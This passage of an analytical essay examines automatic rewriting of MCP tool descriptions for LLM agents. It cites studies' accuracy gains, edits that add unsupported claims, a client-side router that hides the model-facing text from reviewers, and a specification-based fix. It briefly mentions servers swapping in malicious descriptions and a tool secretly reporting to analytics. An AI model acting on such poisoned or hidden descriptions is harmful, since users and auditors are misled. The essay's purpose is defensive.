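| Search finds the right tools | 79.0% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Model selects the right tools | 71.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Model fills in the parameters correctly | 57.5% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| All three, as a product | 32.5% | 56.3% | 61.0% |

The overall score nearly doubled, but the tool descriptions contributed the least. The selection rate rose by a factor of 1.17, compared with 1.24 for search and 1.29 for parameters. After the editing, about four requests in ten would still fail at some step.

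In a smaller test with 30 tools, accuracy on the requests used for editing rose from 60% to 95% in three rounds, and accuracy on held-out requests was also 95%. But Li, You and colleagues split the data so that every combination of tools in the held-out set also appeared in the editing set. The result therefore shows only that the descriptions work for new requests that use familiar combinations of tools.

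The same test only partly supports the idea that models write well for themselves. When Llama 3.3 was the calling model, its own edits led to 76% accuracy on held-out requests, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's edits (75%). But Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 reached 95% and 96% with Sonnet 4.5's edits and only 87% and 81% with Llama's. The editor's skill seems to matter more than whether the editor and the calling model are the same.

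Other evidence suggests that long optimisation is often unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of nine skills (units that work much like tools) for a Microsoft chat agent. On ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools, a single rewrite based on the model's errors raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 4.45 points. Up to ten rounds of rewriting raised it by 4.65. Stopping after one rewrite also makes review easier, because a person has only one new version to read.

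### Edits that score well but may be false

The check in step 4 establishes that the new text produces more of the expected calls. It doesn't establish that the text is true, because the editor sees descriptions and failed requests but not the tool's code. Some of the edits that Li, You and colleagues print as examples illustrate the risk:

| Tool | Change | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
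| `get_product` | "a specific product ID" became "a single product ID per call" | No obvious problem, as the new text is clearer for everyone |
| `chi_square_independence_test` | The description no longer names the chi-square test | Which statistical test does it run? |
| `structural_analysis` | The description now lists "dynamic, static, and seismic analysis" | Does the code support all three? |
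| `ip_geolocation` | An empty list of parameters gained three, including `batch_mode` | Does the server accept these arguments? |

The chi-square edit does little harm because the tool's name still identifies the test. The `ip_geolocation` edit is more worrying. The editor inferred the parameters from requests like the sample, which was for the ZIP codes of three internet addresses. If the server has no batch mode, a model that relies on the new text may make a call that fails. If the three analysis types are inaccurate, the edit has added what Shi and colleagues call overclaimed functionality.

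Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, acknowledge a similar danger. They trained a small model at Intuit to improve a description using only the tool's existing definition. With GPT-4.1 as the calling model, the share of successful requests rose from 49.5% to 74.9% for a film database and from 34.9% to 49.3% for Spotify. Neither service was in the training data.

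One tool rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, and its original description was just "Get Walk Score". The rewriter added that latitude must lie between −90 and 90, which is true of any latitude. It also added that two options accept only the text "1", which depends on how the server works. Guo and colleagues present these additions as correct inferences but warn that the rewriter may sometimes invent limits the server doesn't enforce. They haven't measured how often this happens.

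An invented limit can mislead an auditor more than a missing one. If a rewriter added "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval" to the description of the shop's `refund_order` tool, the agent might behave more cautiously and score just as well. The auditor would wrongly believe that the shop had such a control.

The experiment at Microsoft shows that a description can score well with little information in it. Zhou and colleagues' software gives a model only the skill's name, and the model writes a first description. When one of these drafts replaced a hand-tuned description, the agent's F1 score averaged 78.4%, compared with 79.4% when all nine descriptions were hand-tuned. After a rewrite based on errors, it averaged 79.2%. The whole process took 3.8 minutes for a skill on which a scientist had spent two hours.

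These scores understate the differences between the texts, because the researchers replaced one description at a time and scored the whole agent. They didn't report a test with all nine replaced at once. A model that writes a description from a tool's name and some sample requests can describe side effects accurately only by luck, and the F1 score hardly reflects whether that information is missing.

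Rewording also can't separate two skills that do overlapping jobs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a skill that searches internal knowledge, including information about staff, and another that searches for people. They recommend changing what the skills cover or adding a rule for choosing between them. They suggest identifying such cases by a large gain on the training requests that doesn't carry over to the test. The evidence for this is weak, because both skills they cite scored slightly above the hand-tuned baseline in the main test.

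### The Tool Description Router

In these methods, someone who controls the tool's documentation replaces the old text with the new one. Hasan and colleagues showed that the user's side can do this without the server's author. To compare their rewritten descriptions with the originals, they built the Tool Description Router, a module in the MCP client that works in three steps:

1. A database stores the original description of each tool and the rewritten one, divided into purpose, usage guidance, limitations, parameter explanations and examples.
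2. The person running the agent chooses a setting, such as "original" or "purpose and usage guidance".
3. The router assembles the chosen text for every tool and passes it to the model. The server's code stays the same.

Hasan and colleagues advise companies that build agents to treat tool descriptions as "mutable client-side configurations", which each company can fit to its own model, subject and budget. In their tests, different parts of the text worked best for different models and tasks, which gives some support for this advice, although most of the differences were small.

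MCP has only one description field, but the router in effect creates two texts. The directory publishes the description its reviewers approved, while the model may act on another that only the agent's operator has seen. A hash of the server's text would still match the approved version, so it wouldn't reveal the change. OpenAI holds back unreviewed descriptions from ChatGPT and Codex, but that practice doesn't cover what a company puts into its own agent.

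The split can also protect the user. A company that stores its own reviewed copy of a description is safe from a server that later swaps in a malicious one, as in the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA cites. The company can also delete a claim such as "the most effective function" before the model reads it. But it has to notice when the tool itself changes, since its stored copy won't update automatically.

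Hasan and colleagues also suggest retrying failed tasks with a shorter description. In location tasks, GPT-4.1 solved partly different tasks with the full description than with the best shorter one, so they estimate that such retries could raise success from 31% to 37.8%. A second attempt with the full description might also have solved some of these tasks. If a company adopted this method, an agent could act on two descriptions of the same tool within one task, and the log would have to show which description preceded each call.

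### What an optimiser has no reason to keep

None of the studies measured what auditors lost through the edits, so the following argument is an inference from how these methods work.

The formula for Li, You and colleagues' method counts only correct calls. Suppose the editor fixes a confusion between `refund_order` and `cancel_order` but also drops the line that names the payments team as the owner. The score rises, so the software keeps the edit. If a later edit only restores the owner's name, the score stays the same and the software rejects it. Useful edits can therefore remove sentences meant for auditors, and later edits can't easily restore them.

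Some sentences might even lower the score. The warning "Nobody can reverse a refund" could make the model less likely to issue refunds that the test counts as correct, which could lead the optimiser to remove it. The shop could reduce this risk by adding test requests for which the right response is to ask first or refuse. It would be harder to write a test request for which including the owner's name in the description raises the score.

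The patterns that Guo and colleagues' rewriter learned somewhat support this argument. The researchers sort these patterns into five categories: when to use the tool, which other tools it depends on, what it returns, which parameter values are valid and which parameters go together. None covers side effects, personal data or whether an action is reversible. The rewritten descriptions are much more detailed than the originals, with 94.2% stating parameter constraints, up from fewer than 12%, but the added detail is the kind that helps a caller.

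The damage is limited, partly because Li, You and colleagues instruct their editor to write clearly, and it changes a tool's text only when the tool appears in a failed case. Many facts also matter to both readers, such as the $200 limit on refunds. If a model breaks that limit in testing, the optimiser can improve the results by stating the limit in the description. Rewriting is most likely to lose facts that no test request depends on.

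### The case for one text

The simplest way to avoid a split is to give everyone the same good description. Anthropic has observed that the tools that suit agents best are also intuitive for people, which supports this approach. The observation comes from practice rather than a test on people, but the changes Anthropic recommends make it plausible. They include renaming a parameter from `user` to `user_id`, returning names instead of long codes, and replacing three calendar tools with one called `schedule_event`. A person new to the tools would probably welcome all of these. The edit to `get_product`, which told the model to look up one product per call, also helps a human reader.

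Using one text also prevents contradictions between two fields and instructions hidden from the reviewer, both of which were possible with the ChatGPT plugins' separate descriptions. If an optimiser deletes the warning about irreversible refunds from the only description, a reviewer who knows what to look for can see that it is missing. A tool seems to lose few calls because of the extra length, judging by Wang and colleagues' test of concise descriptions.

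A tool can be intuitive and still need explaining to an auditor. Anthropic suggests replacing three tools that fetch a customer's details, transactions and notes with a single `get_customer_context`. The combined tool is easy to understand, but it gives the agent a customer's entire recent history when the question may concern one payment. An auditor would want to know why that is necessary and who can see the result.

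One text is probably enough for a tool that converts units or looks up train times. For a tool that moves money or handles personal data, answering the auditor's questions takes more space, and the company may also want to reword the text for the model whenever it changes models. The company then needs a way to change one text without losing track of the facts.

### Two texts from one specification

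One way to do this is to make neither text the original. The company writes a specification, a list of facts about the tool with the basis for each, and derives both texts from it. For `refund_order`, part of the invented specification might look like this:

| Fact and its basis | Model-facing text | Human-facing text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $200 per refund (server code) | "The maximum is 20,000 cents." | "The server rejects any refund above $200." |
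| Unshipped orders go to `cancel_order` (author's advice) | "If the order has not shipped, call cancel_order." | "We tell the agent to cancel unshipped orders instead. The server does not enforce this." |
| Refunds are irreversible (payment processor's terms) | "Refunds are final, so confirm the amount first." | "Nobody can reverse a refund once the processor accepts it." |
| The payments team owns the tool (company records) | Nothing | "The owner is the payments team." |

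Recording the basis prevents the auditor from mistaking advice for a control, because the human-facing text has to state which limits the server enforces.

A reviewer first approves the specification and compares the entries about behaviour with the code. A model can then write both texts, and an optimiser can tune the one for the calling model within limits:

$$\widetilde{D} = \arg\max_{D \in A(S)}\ \mathrm{eval}\big(M(D, X),\, Y\big)$$

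This is the earlier formula with one added condition. *S* is the specification, and *A*(*S*) is the set of texts that include every fact the reviewer has marked as essential for the model and contain no claim that *S* doesn't support. The optimiser could reword the sentence about irreversible refunds, but it couldn't delete it or add an unsupported $500 approval rule. The condition might reduce accuracy, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

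Before each release, a program should list the claims in both texts, match them to the specification, and report any claim without a matching entry, any missing essential fact, and any instruction about money, data or consent that appears only in the model's text. Language models would have to do most of this matching and will make mistakes, so a person should read the differences when a tool is risky.

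The specification can be false even when the texts agree. *ToolUniverse* (2025), a platform for scientific AI agents, includes an optimiser that could help by generating test cases, running the tool and revising the description to fit the results. A tool for issuing refunds would need a test account for this, and running a tool may not reveal everything it does. Shi and colleagues' weather tool would pass every such test while sending undisclosed reports to an analytics service.

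For each release, the company should store the specification, both texts, the test results and the name of the model it tuned the wording for. The log of each call then needs only the text the client sent and a reference to that release. If the company moves to a new model and retunes its descriptions, the reviewer can concentrate on the changed wording, because the approved facts stay the same until the tool changes.

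A company that uses someone else's server usually has no such specification, so it has to start from the published description and whatever it can learn from the code or tests. Hasan and colleagues propose a change to MCP that would help, with a separate field for each of the five parts that their router stores. A client short of space could then shorten the text without rewriting it, by loading only the purpose at first and the rest when the model needs it. The reviewer would see every field, and the log could list the ones the model received. The owner's name and the handling of customers' data would still need a field of their own.
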